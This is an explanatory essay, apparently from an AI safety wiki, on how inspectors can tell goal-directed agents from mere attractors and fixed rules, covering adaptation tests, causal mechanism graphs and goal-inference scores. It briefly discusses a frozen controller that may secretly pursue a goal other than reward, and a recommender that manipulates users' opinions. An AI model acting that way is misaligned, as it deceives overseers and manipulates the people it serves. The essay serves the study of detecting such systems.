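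### Is every attractor an optimizer?

Some researchers accept that a ball settling at the bottom of a valley is an optimizer. *Defining optimization* counts attractors as optimizers and treats agents as the more interesting class. In *About this wiki*, Alex Altair presents such statements as the opinion of Dovetail, the research group behind the wiki, and not as settled doctrine. In a discussion of the *draft introduction to optimization*, Altair defends the broad definition on the grounds that optimization is the weaker notion and agents are one type of optimizer. Altair expects the really dangerous AI systems to be agents, but thinks they may be easier to understand once people agree about optimizers, the simpler class.

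The draft illustrates the range with an imaginary foggy planet. Space probes that land there keep rolling toward one another, because craters cover the ground. Later a rocket carries samples from the planet back to Earth. Both are optimizing systems, but a probe would reach the bottom of a crater whatever was inside it, while the rocket works only if its parts have a very specific arrangement. To measure the difference, Altair adapts Yudkowsky's count of bits so that it compares two states. If $p_x$ is the probability of a state at least as good as $x$, a system that moves from $x$ to $y$ has achieved

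$$\log_2 \frac{p_x}{p_y}$$

bits of optimization. If there are eight equally likely positions between the rim and the bottom, a probe that rolls from the worst to the best gains $\log_2 8$, or three bits. However, somebody who already knew about the crater would have expected to find the probe at the bottom, and would credit it with almost nothing. Altair says openly that the number depends on what one chooses to measure against.

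The philosopher Mark Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that it is a mistake to accept every such case. Marbles in bowls and swinging pendulums are everywhere, and if they all have goals, the word "goal" becomes as uninformative as "optimizer" does when it covers bottle caps. Bedau adds that a faulty system would count as aiming at whatever its fault makes it do, so a broken thermostat that holds a room at 35 degrees would have the goal of keeping it at 35 degrees. This second consequence is hardly a defect for a safety team, which needs to know what the system tends toward, whatever it was meant to do.

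Bedau also shows how hard it is to find a criterion that counts the kidneys as goal-directed but excludes the pendulum. The kidneys and muscles together hold the blood at about 90% water, which Bedau regards as a real case of goal-directedness. One proposal, based on the work of the philosopher Ernest Nagel, is that at least two independent variables must govern the system. A pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with temperature meets this condition. Requiring two independent *restoring* forces does not help, because gravity and magnetism both bring back a steel pendulum with a magnet underneath. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood. Nagel later suggested that the balance of forces must come from the way the system is built, as in a steam engine with a governor.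 But a marble in a bowl also meets this condition, because the balance depends on the bowl being intact.

Bedau traces these failures to the attempt to define goals without mentioning value. His examples don't support a conclusion that strong. They show that several conditions fail, all of which concern the forces on a system rather than how the system selects what to do.

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, proposes the narrower rule that a goal is a far-from-equilibrium attractor, which lasts only while energy flows through the system. This rule excludes the ball, which needs no energy to stay at the bottom, but it seems to include a candle flame, which regains its shape after a puff of air and goes out when the wax is gone.

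Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, object that the rule also excludes systems with no meaningful energy, and suggest a continuum from the ball in a bowl to much richer cases. They studied Lenia, a simulated grid in which every cell repeatedly updates its value from those of its neighbours. Some patterns in Lenia move across the grid while keeping their shape. Cool and colleagues put four of these into ten environments with blank regions that gave no information to nearby cells, and started each pattern in 360 different directions. Three tended to turn away from the blank regions, and the fourth usually fell apart when it met one.

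Someone who saw only the paths might well conclude that three of the patterns had the goal of avoiding blank regions. The researchers placed a small blank patch on each part of each pattern in turn. The patterns made large turns only during long recoveries in which they became badly distorted and nearly broke up. The rules restore a pattern's shape but not its direction, so a pattern that survives a serious disturbance may end up moving in a new direction. The avoidance is a by-product of regaining shape. The experiments covered only four patterns and one type of disturbance, but they show that an observer can misidentify the target of a system that recovers reliably.

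López-Díaz and Gershenson reserve agency for systems that adjust to possible futures, and they point out that a system can be robust and maintain itself while doing little more than restoring a previous state. An outside observer can find it hard to tell these two kinds of system apart. For example, the Lenia patterns react only to a gap in what their outer cells can already detect, but because they begin to turn before any part of them enters the blank region, they appear to have foresight.

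## Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

The Lenia patterns turn away from blank regions only as a by-product of regaining their shape. To separate by-products from goals, an inspector can change the effects of a system's actions, let the system learn about the change, and see whether it acts differently. Kenton and colleagues use this adaptation test to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

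Their example of a passive object is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as a valve could, but would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm, by contrast, sets its prices to make a profit. If its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably change its prices. The underlying idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described agents as systems moved by reasons.

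The test has to change an action's effects while leaving its causes the same. Reshaping the ground under a ball in a valley changes how the ball rolls, which can look like adaptation, but the ground is a cause of the ball's motion. If someone instead digs a pit further along its path, the ball sets off as before, while a hiker who had heard about the pit would take another route. So the ball fails this test, although it met Flint's definition of an optimizing system.

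Kenton and colleagues also point out that Flint leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent. We can apply the adaptation test to each part separately. If the robot that carries the ball downhill could learn that its controls had been reversed, it would send different commands, but the ball and the valley could not adapt in this way.

### A mouse on ice

To make the test precise, Kenton and colleagues use causal graphs, in which arrows connect variables. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first while holding all the others fixed changes the second, or at least its probabilities. Setting a variable from outside in this way is called an intervention.

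Their main example is a mouse on an icy floor with three squares in a row. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right ($D$). Its new position ($X$) matches its choice with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility ($U$) of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it does not. The choice affects the position, which affects the utility:

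$$D \rightarrow X \rightarrow U$$

A mouse that goes right finds the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability of this is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

while going left succeeds with probability 0.30. Now suppose someone sets $q$ to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. Going right then succeeds with probability $0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.30$ and going left with probability 0.70. A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change should switch.

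The graph above cannot show this switch, because it leaves out $p$, $q$ and the mouse's rule for choosing. Kenton and colleagues therefore give every variable a partner, called a mechanism variable and written with a tilde, which sets how the variable depends on the ones before it. $\widetilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule, $\widetilde{X}$ is how slippery the floor is, and $\widetilde{U}$ is where the cheese tends to be. Arrows can connect the mechanisms as well:

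$$\widetilde{X} \rightarrow \widetilde{D} \leftarrow \widetilde{U}$$

These arrows run from the consequences of the choice back to the rule behind it. They mean that the mouse's rule depends on what its choices tend to cause, not that anything travels backward in time.

Most natural processes have no such arrows. Causality researchers often assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one doesn't change the others. For example, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Kenton and colleagues note that this assumption fails when an agent is present, because an agent's rule changes when other mechanisms do. If a graph has no arrows between mechanisms, their method finds no agents in it.

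An inspector could also miss an agent by making the wrong changes. Going right beats going left by $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, so the better choice flips only when $p$ or $q$ crosses one half. If $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6, going right succeeds with probability 0.55, which is lower than before but still better than going left, so a sensible mouse keeps going right. If $q$ falls to 0.1 while the floor becomes so slippery that $p$ is 0.25, the two changes cancel out and going right is still better. The inspector needs to make one change at a time, each large enough to flip the better choice.

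A mouse that could see the cheese would be harder to test. Its best rule would be "go toward the cheese" whatever the value of $q$, so moving the cheese would change where the mouse went but not its rule. The inspector would have to change something else, such as making the floor carry the mouse the wrong way more than half the time.

### Changes the system can learn about

A failure to adapt is little evidence that a system lacks a goal if the system had no chance to learn of the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse in the grid repeatedly, so that it can learn from earlier trials. If the cheese is usually on the left from then on, the mouse can discover this and change its rule. If someone moves the cheese in only one trial, after the mouse has settled on a rule, the mouse will probably go right as usual, but this doesn't show that it doesn't care about cheese.

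The lasting change is an intervention on a mechanism variable, and the single surprise is an intervention on an ordinary one. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) calls these "pre-policy" and "post-policy" interventions, because the first comes before the agent selects its policy and the second comes after. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this to several agents, each of which decides based on the changes visible to it. An inspector could apply this by revealing a change to only one component at a time. If the behaviour changes only when the planning module receives the information, the adaptation probably depends on that module.

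Kenton and colleagues use a bandit algorithm to show how arrows between mechanisms arise. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, like a gambler choosing among slot machines, and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on its first pick and the reward it received. That reward depends on the reward mechanism, which determines how much each option yields, so changing the mechanism changes the later policy. When the diagram leaves out the individual rounds, it shows this dependence as an arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy.

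### Three algorithms

The first algorithm takes experimental results showing how each variable behaves under interventions on the others. It returns a graph of the ordinary variables and their mechanisms. To decide whether to draw an arrow from one variable to another, it varies the first, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the second responds.

It then labels some of the arrows between mechanisms as "terminal", which marks outcomes that an agent values for their own sake. An arrow from an outcome's mechanism to a policy has to pass two checks:

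- The policy still responds when the outcome no longer affects anything further. Otherwise the outcome was only a means to something else.
- The policy stops responding when the choice no longer affects anything. Otherwise the response had nothing to do with what the choice brings about.

The arrow from the cheese's location to the mouse's rule passes both tests. The arrow from the slippery floor fails the first, because the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese. If its position made no difference to its chance of getting cheese, the mouse would stop taking into account how slippery the floor is.

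The second algorithm converts this labelled graph into a game graph, which shows which variables are decisions, utilities or chance variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The third algorithm does the reverse, converting a game graph into a labelled graph of mechanisms.

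Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together recover the correct game graph under five assumptions. Agents must choose the best available rule after every intervention, and they must break ties in a fixed order so that they don't switch rules without a reason. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its inputs in any deterministic way. Each agent's decisions must be able to affect its own utility, and separate agents must not share a utility. Only decisions may have incoming terminal arrows. Two further theorems show that the second and third algorithms undo each other, but one direction requires extra conditions because a graph of mechanisms can hold more information than a game graph.

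The last of the five assumptions rules out by stipulation anything that responds to its own effects without being a decision, and such things are the most likely false positives. Without the full set of assumptions, the method can still find a decision if the graph includes an outcome that matters enough to the agent, and if the experimenter can make changes that alter the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the method may then also label non-decisions as decisions.

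The second algorithm can misidentify agents when the assumption about utilities fails. For example, if a person and a robot assistant share one utility, the algorithm merges them into a single agent. If two agents each affect only the other's utility, it can misclassify one of them as a chance event, which is a false negative.

The method also requires many tests. The first algorithm, as written, tests each pair of variables under every combination of settings for the rest. For 20 variables with two values each, that is $2^{18}$, or about 262,000 combinations per pair, although more efficient procedures exist. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote a summary with Kenton and others, replied in its discussion that the work's main value is conceptual. Everitt thinks the experiment should be possible in principle, so that people know what they are claiming when they call something an agent. A safety team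 can also get some use from the idea without running the whole algorithm, by testing one suspected decision against one or two outcomes.

Earlier researchers proposed training a content recommender to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues argue that whether this works depends on how the developers obtain the predictions. If they fit the model to past clicks, the data already reflect how people react to recommended content, so a change in those reactions would change the predictions and, through them, the recommender's policy. By the adaptation test, the recommender would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even though its developers tried to prevent this.

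### Thermostats, frozen policies and their makers

An ordinary thermostat does not adjust when someone rewires its heater to cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. But its designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its creation process counts as an agent.

They reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. A frozen policy generally won't adapt to a change in what its actions do unless it is retrained in the new environment. So the policy alone is generally not an agent, but the training process is. They consider this important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

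In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and timescale. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. On this view, including the creation process means watching for adaptation over a longer period.

Almost every artefact adapts over a long enough period, which is a problem for this test. If bottle necks were wider, designers would make wider caps, so a cap taken together with its creation process also counts as an agent. The pipe rock would count too if a plumber had cut it to fit. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer. If a graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the algorithm labels the blueprint as the decision. If the graph leaves out the blueprint, the algorithm labels the thermometer instead. They find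 this reasonable because somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer. But an inspector who took the label to mean that the thermometer was choosing anything would be making the kind of false positive the test was meant to prevent.

Asked about spinal reflexes, Everitt replied that evolution would have produced different reflexes in a different kind of world. Everitt therefore traced the agency behind a reflex to evolution, and the agency behind a thermostat to its designers. Everitt contrasted these with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. An inspector needs this distinction, but Everitt described the idea as only half developed.

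Until someone develops it, an inspector should record the verdicts on the system and its designers separately. For example, the inspector should write "the thermostat does not adapt, but its designers would" rather than "the thermostat is an agent", which doesn't specify which of them would adapt.

The two verdicts together can still miss the system that worried Filan, a controller that earns high reward in training but chooses actions by some other measure. Suppose the controller is frozen and cannot learn of changes. It does not adapt when tested alone, so it doesn't count as an agent. It does count as an agent that pursues reward when tested with its training process, because retraining would produce a policy that earns reward under the new conditions. Neither result shows which measure the controller uses.

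### Parts and wholes

The boundary can also be too narrow. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. The actor optimizes only for the critic's rating and the critic only for accurate prediction, yet the system as a whole seems to pursue reward.

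Kenton and colleagues suggested that the actor and the critic could be accurately described as a single agent pursuing reward, but they did not prove it. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove it for the one-step case in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a coarse description as faithful to a detailed one only if interventions have matching results in both, and they show that the single-agent description meets this standard. A safety team that tested the actor and the critic separately could conclude that neither pursues reward and miss that the two together do.

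If any goal is allowed, anything counts as acting rationally, since even a rock does as well as possible at a goal for which every outcome is equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues also exclude such cases by calling an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in at least some circumstances when the mechanisms around it change.

They then prove a limited result about collections of passive parts. If none of the mechanisms that make up a supposed decision respond to any other mechanism, describing them as one larger whole does not create a non-trivial agent. The result requires the coarse description to be faithful in a strong sense and to keep different inputs to the decision distinct. Under those conditions, a safeguard made entirely of fixed rules does not become an agent just because someone redraws the boundary around it. Whether this covers a frozen neural network depends on whether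 its policy is really fixed.

### What counts as the policy?

In the discussion with Kenton and colleagues, Ryan Carey argued that the test works well once somebody has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but that a physical system does not come with that division. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, gives an example. One can draw essentially the same mouse model with or without the mechanism labels, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the version with labels.

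Everitt answered that when the same situation recurs, as in the bandit example, the mechanisms are whatever stays the same within a round and can change between rounds. Roman Leventov, in a critique of Kenton and colleagues, objected that this fails for agents that reflect and plan, because they can switch policy after a single event, as a person might after burning a hand on a stove.

Language models bring out the problem. Their parameters are frozen while people use them, but each response depends on the context, the text the model has in front of it, which may include instructions, earlier results and saved notes. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $o$ for the latest observation, $c$ for the rest of the context and $a$ for the action. The network computes

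$$a = f_\theta(o, c)$$

If the policy is the whole function $f_\theta$, it never changes, so the model fails the adaptation test no matter how well it responds to new information. But for any fixed context $c$, the model also has a working rule that maps observations to actions, and this rule can change whenever the context does.

The bandit algorithm is a good reason to focus on the working rule. Its program never changes either, but it keeps a record of past rewards that affects its later choices. If Kenton and colleagues are right to count it as an agent, then a frozen network whose context holds a record of past results should be eligible too, since it seems arbitrary to require that the record be in the parameters. They allow for this by writing that a frozen policy "in general" won't be an agent.

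Later work mostly moves in this direction. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies, so the map can stay fixed while the policy changes. In the paper's example, an AI system answers questions about the weather using a station's reports, and learns during deployment that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If its score depends on the real weather, a capable agent will stop repeating the report and infer the wind from the other measurements or from what is usual. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly distinguishes executing a policy from generating one. When a system works out what to do at runtime, its policy does not exist in advance, so people have to verify the generator instead.

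Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the adaptation test. They require a system to generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They rate a thermostat as having no adaptation and language models as having contextual adaptation, which leaves their parameters unchanged. A robotic gripper that updates its parameters when one of its fingers becomes less responsive has a stronger, parametric kind.

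However, contextual adaptation is easy to find, because many fixed rules respond to context. Some thermostats have a switch for heating or cooling. When somebody switches one from heating to cooling, it turns the equipment on when the room is too warm instead of too cold. It therefore handles the change that Kenton and colleagues' thermostat could not, but its designers foresaw that one change and built in the response. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that responsiveness is not sufficient evidence of learning.

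### Testing a system that learns from its context

Suppose the program that has to buy a plane ticket is a language model, and it reserves a seat to hold the price. The inspector could tell it that reservations no longer hold prices. If it then buys at once or watches the fare instead of reserving, its working rule has changed in a way that suits the goal.

One such result could have other explanations, so the inspector should try a few variations. The message should describe the new effect without recommending an action, since otherwise the program might simply be obeying. The inspector should also try the message when reservations have no bearing on the ticket, as in Kenton and colleagues' second check. A program that changes its behaviour even then is probably reacting to the words. Finally, the inspector should try changes that a designer is unlikely to have foreseen, because a system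 that copes with many of them is harder to explain as a set of built-in switches.

Letting the program discover the change for itself would be even better. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it receives real feedback from the world, though mostly as text in the model's context. That feedback changes the model's parameters only if developers use it for further training. Any adaptation that depends on the context may therefore disappear when the session ends, unless the surrounding software saves notes.

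*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests whether language model agents learn from experience in unfamiliar games. In one game, an agent running the model Opus 5 had to give guests rooms without breaking certain taboos, such as placing an actor next to a scholar. It knew the taboos, but it filled the rooms greedily and had no safe room left for the last actor. It then wrote that it needed to keep some rooms in reserve, and changed its plan. Its score rose from 100 to 115, but the guest lists had also changed, so the new plan is better evidence of learning than the score. The case shows an agent learning what its actions lead to, but not how it would respond if those effects changed.

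In another game, the same model tried to fuse two gems and failed. It concluded that it should "never combine tier-3 gems", treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating a plan that scored 426. If somebody had then changed the game so that such fusions worked, the model would probably never have discovered the change. An inspector might have concluded from its fixed behaviour that it had no goal, when it had only stopped experimenting. These cases were chosen to illustrate what can happen and do not show how often it does.

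### A planner that never gets the news

The chess engine with frozen parameters can pass or fail depending on how it is built. Suppose it has a separate module that lists the legal moves, and it searches the continuations that the module allows. If the inspector changes the rules of the game and updates the module, the engine will search different continuations and play different moves, still trying to win, even though the parameters of its trained network stay the same.

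Suppose that the engine has no such module, and that a single network turns each position directly into a move. The network keeps no record of earlier games and accepts no messages, so if the rules change, it will keep playing by the old ones. It would fail the test whether it had learned to look ahead, using knowledge of the old rules stored in its parameters, or had only learned which moves tend to go with which positions.

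So a negative result is informative only if the system could have learned of the change. A person who hasn't heard that the rules have changed will also play by the old ones, and nobody would conclude that this person isn't trying to win. Unlike the person, who can be told, the network can't learn of the change without retraining. It is like the pipe rock in that respect, but it may still be choosing its moves because of where they lead. An inspector would need other evidence to find out, such as how well a goal predicts its moves or signs of planning inside the network.

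## Is the system better predicted by a goal than by a rule?

When a chess network fails the adaptation test only because it has no way to find out about new rules, an inspector can still ask how well "it is trying to win" predicts its moves. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance is to work from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance is to assume that the thing will work as designed. This lets almost anyone predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium.

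Taking the intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, then predict that it will act on them. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great detail really does have beliefs.

People also use the strategy on very simple things. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into a worse one, and used this idea to protect a water pump. So, as Yudkowsky argued about the coin that always lands heads, a description in terms of a goal has to do better than the other available descriptions.

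### A goal for every behaviour

If the test were only whether some goal fits the behaviour, everything would pass. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground. A utility function scores outcomes by how desirable they are. If the creature's utility function returns 1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else, it maximizes its utility with every twitch.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a general version of this for systems that take in sensor readings and put out actions. For any deterministic system, they can construct an imaginary environment and a goal for which its behaviour is the only best one, because any deviation would remove all chance of success. A fixed word filter is deterministic, so it has such a goal. Behaviour with some randomness in it does not, so a rusted lever meets this standard but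 a person who sometimes tosses a coin doesn't. McGregor and colleagues describe the theorem as a challenge for anyone who hopes to recognize agents by some special feature of their behaviour.

However, these goals, constructed to fit the behavior, are useless for prediction. Nobody can write down the twitching creature's utility function without already knowing what the creature will do, so the function cannot predict the next twitch. "It wants to win at chess" takes only a few words and predicts moves in positions that nobody has examined yet. A useful goal description must likewise be short and predict something new.

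### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison into a calculation. The paper calls a system a device when describing it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when describing it by the goal it pursues. Every physical system can be described both ways, so the calculation compares how well each description accounts for what the system did.

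In their informal examples, Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, while "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is on the borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. It can choose good moves without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal is easy to state.

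The method combines many rules into one mixture and many goals into another, and gives each rule or goal a weight for how plausible it was beforehand. Let $M_d$ be the probability that the device mixture gives to the system's actual outputs, and $M_g$ the probability that the agent mixture gives to them. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

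The weights penalize goals tailored to fit the system's behavior. In the most general version, a description $\ell$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so a goal that lists every movement gets a low weight and does no better than a rule that lists every movement. This weighting also answers part of Filan's worry that nothing is an optimizer to someone who has the source code, because a long program counts as a long description even if the inspector has a copy of it.

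Orseau and colleagues tried a simpler version on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where they could move a triangle along any path. In the device models, each move depends on the last move and the kind of cell in front. These inputs have 24 combinations, and each combination can lead to any of four moves, so there are $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, possible deterministic rules. In the agent models, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with some probability of a wrong move at each step.

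| Path of the triangle | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 0.00 |
| Follows the walls | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 1.00 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 1.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

These figures are rounded. On the straight path, the agent mixture assigned the triangle's moves about 940 times as much probability as the device mixture did. The 66-step path shows that an inefficient system can still count as an agent if the balloon is hard enough to reach by following a simple rule.

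Some of the verdicts depend on which models the researchers included. The triangle that switched balloons counted as an agent only because they had included agents that change their goals. With only one fixed goal per agent, the device mixture would have explained the path much better, giving a false negative. The wall-follower might seem to be trying to avoid walls, but the researchers did not test for that because it was not on their list of goals. The random path got a 92% probability of being a device, although both mixtures predicted it badly, because the method assumes that one of them is right.

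The comparison also depends on how computing time is treated. If the rules include every possible program, with no penalty for running time, then one of them simulates an agent that pursues a goal. The goal description can then never beat the best rule by more than the length of that simulator, however long the inspector watches. Orseau and colleagues consider giving slow programs less weight. But the agent description's planning time would still go unpenalized, so everything might then look like an agent, and they suggest penalizing long goals more heavily to compensate. The system under test doesn't determine how large these penalties should be.

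### Better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a score instead of a choice between two categories. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the amount by which a goal predicts a system's decisions better than random guessing does. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$, it is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\hat\pi \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \hat\pi(D \mid \mathrm{pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

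Each $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is the information the system has when making it, and $|D|$ is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well a model $\hat\pi$ predicts the decision, and the second measures how well a random guess among the options would predict it. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages the difference over the system's actual behavior.

The set $\Pi_U$ contains models of something that pursues $U$, at every level of success from the worst possible to the best. Each model is as random as it can be for its level of success, so it assumes nothing else about the system. The maximum picks the level that predicts the system best. A clumsy system can therefore still get a positive score. For a single decision, the models have the form

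$$\hat\pi(d) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d]}$$

where $\beta = 0$ means choosing at random and a very large $\beta$ means almost always choosing the best option.

MEG avoids the problem of the twitching creature by letting the inspector score outcomes without scoring the system's own actions. If $U$ could refer to the actions, every deterministic policy would get the highest possible score for some $U$. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces would therefore be uninformative.

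The paper's experiments use a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row, where wind sometimes pushes the agent toward the edge. The first experiment mixed random moves into a policy. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 50%, the score for the environment's actual reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2. The second experiment used optimal policies but made the task easier by enlarging the goal region from one square to four. It compared the score for the actual reward with the score for the best-fitting utility function that a small neural network could find.

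| Length of the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly fell as the task became easier, because more policies do well at an easy task and success is weaker evidence of trying. The other score stayed high. The policies always went to the nearest part of the goal region, so they looked like systems that wanted only those squares. (The second score should never be lower than the first, but the search does not always find the best goal, as the top row shows.)

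According to a theorem in the paper, if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier outcome, under whichever utility function fits best, is at least as high as its score for the later one. An inspector may therefore not have to watch for a week to detect a goal for next week, because the system should already look goal-directed toward something tomorrow. But the theorem also implies that a high score cannot show whether the system pursues an outcome for its own sake or as a means.

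### A device stuck on the best option

The formula is easy to follow in a case with one decision and two options. Let option A have a utility of 1 and option B a utility of 0, and suppose the system picks A with probability $p$. The best-fitting model also picks A with probability $p$, so the score is

$$\mathrm{MEG} = \log 2 + p \log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

A system that chooses at random has $p = 0.5$ and scores 0. With $p = 0.8$ the score is 0.19, and a system that always takes A scores $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which is the maximum. (So does a system that always takes B. The paper suggests giving such scores a minus sign.)

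Suppose the system is a lever that has rusted in position A. It takes A with probability 1, so it also scores $\log 2$, the highest possible score. This is a false positive, and it occurs because the formula depends only on the policy and the environment, not on how the policy came about.

Kenton and colleagues had already made this objection to Orseau and colleagues' method. The method uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it may mistake something that is optimal by accident, like the rock that happens to fit a pipe, for an agent. They add that behaviour in a single choice between two options already has the shortest possible description, so a goal cannot compress it further.

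The rusted lever scores 0 if we count it as having only one option, since then $|D| = 1$ and $\log 1 = 0$. But to count it that way, the inspector must know which options were really open to the system. Watching its behavior isn't enough, because someone who always takes the better option also never takes the other one.

Varying the situation helps more. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores $\log 2$. One that always goes left finds the cheese half the time, so the hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts its moves no better than guessing, and it scores 0. A stuck device likewise loses its score when the best option changes from case to case.

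However, a fixed rule that responds to the situation keeps its score. Let the utility be 1 whenever the word filter blocks a message with a banned word or delivers a message without one. The filter does this every time, and any other policy would do worse, so it scores the full $\log 2$ on every message. A human censor with the same list and aim would score no higher.

MEG compares a goal's predictions with chance, never with a rule's predictions. Orseau and colleagues' method does include rules in the comparison, and it would probably class the filter as a borderline case, like the thermostat, because "block messages that contain these words" is about as short as "keep these words out". An inspector who finds a high MEG score should therefore look for a simple rule that predicts the behaviour equally well. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also suggests calculating the score after changing the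 system's environment, as in the adaptation test, but leaves this to later work.

### Stones, black holes and useless keys

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticize such measures with variations on the mouse and cheese example. In one there is no cheese, so every path is equally good, including aimless wandering. In another, a stone replaces the mouse and does as well as it can because it cannot move. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. If doing as well as possible at a goal were enough for having it, the stone would have the goal of reaching the cheese, and the mouse would have the goal of reaching the black hole.

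*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that a system always scores 0 for a utility function that its decisions cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the stone example. They are less sure that it resolves the black hole example, because the mouse's choice does lead to different states, even though those states happen to have the same utility.

The definition also seems to handle the black hole. If every policy achieves the same utility, there is only one level of success, and the most random policy that achieves it is blind guessing, so the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest score available in such cases, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. That is true, but a score of 0 means only that the behaviour provides no evidence for the goal. A mouse that wanted to fall into the black hole would also score 0, because it would fall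 in no matter which way it went, and watching it could not reveal what it wanted.

The reply does not refute their point about description. If the utility can depend on which side the mouse enters from, a mouse that always goes left scores $\log 2$ for entering from the left, so somebody has to decide whether entering from a different side counts as a different outcome.

A goal can be described at different levels of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, to eat now or later, or it may only want to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. These goals often predict the same behaviour. The model behind MEG also assumes a single agent in an environment that does not respond strategically. This assumption fails if two mice compete for the cheese, because the best move for each depends on what the other will do. Methods from game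 theory can handle this, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem of description in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through fully visible grids toward a goal square. It made fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more obstacles, which may reflect limited ability rather than weaker commitment to the goal. When the researchers rotated or reflected the grids, which left the difficulty unchanged, they found no significant difference in the model's behaviour.

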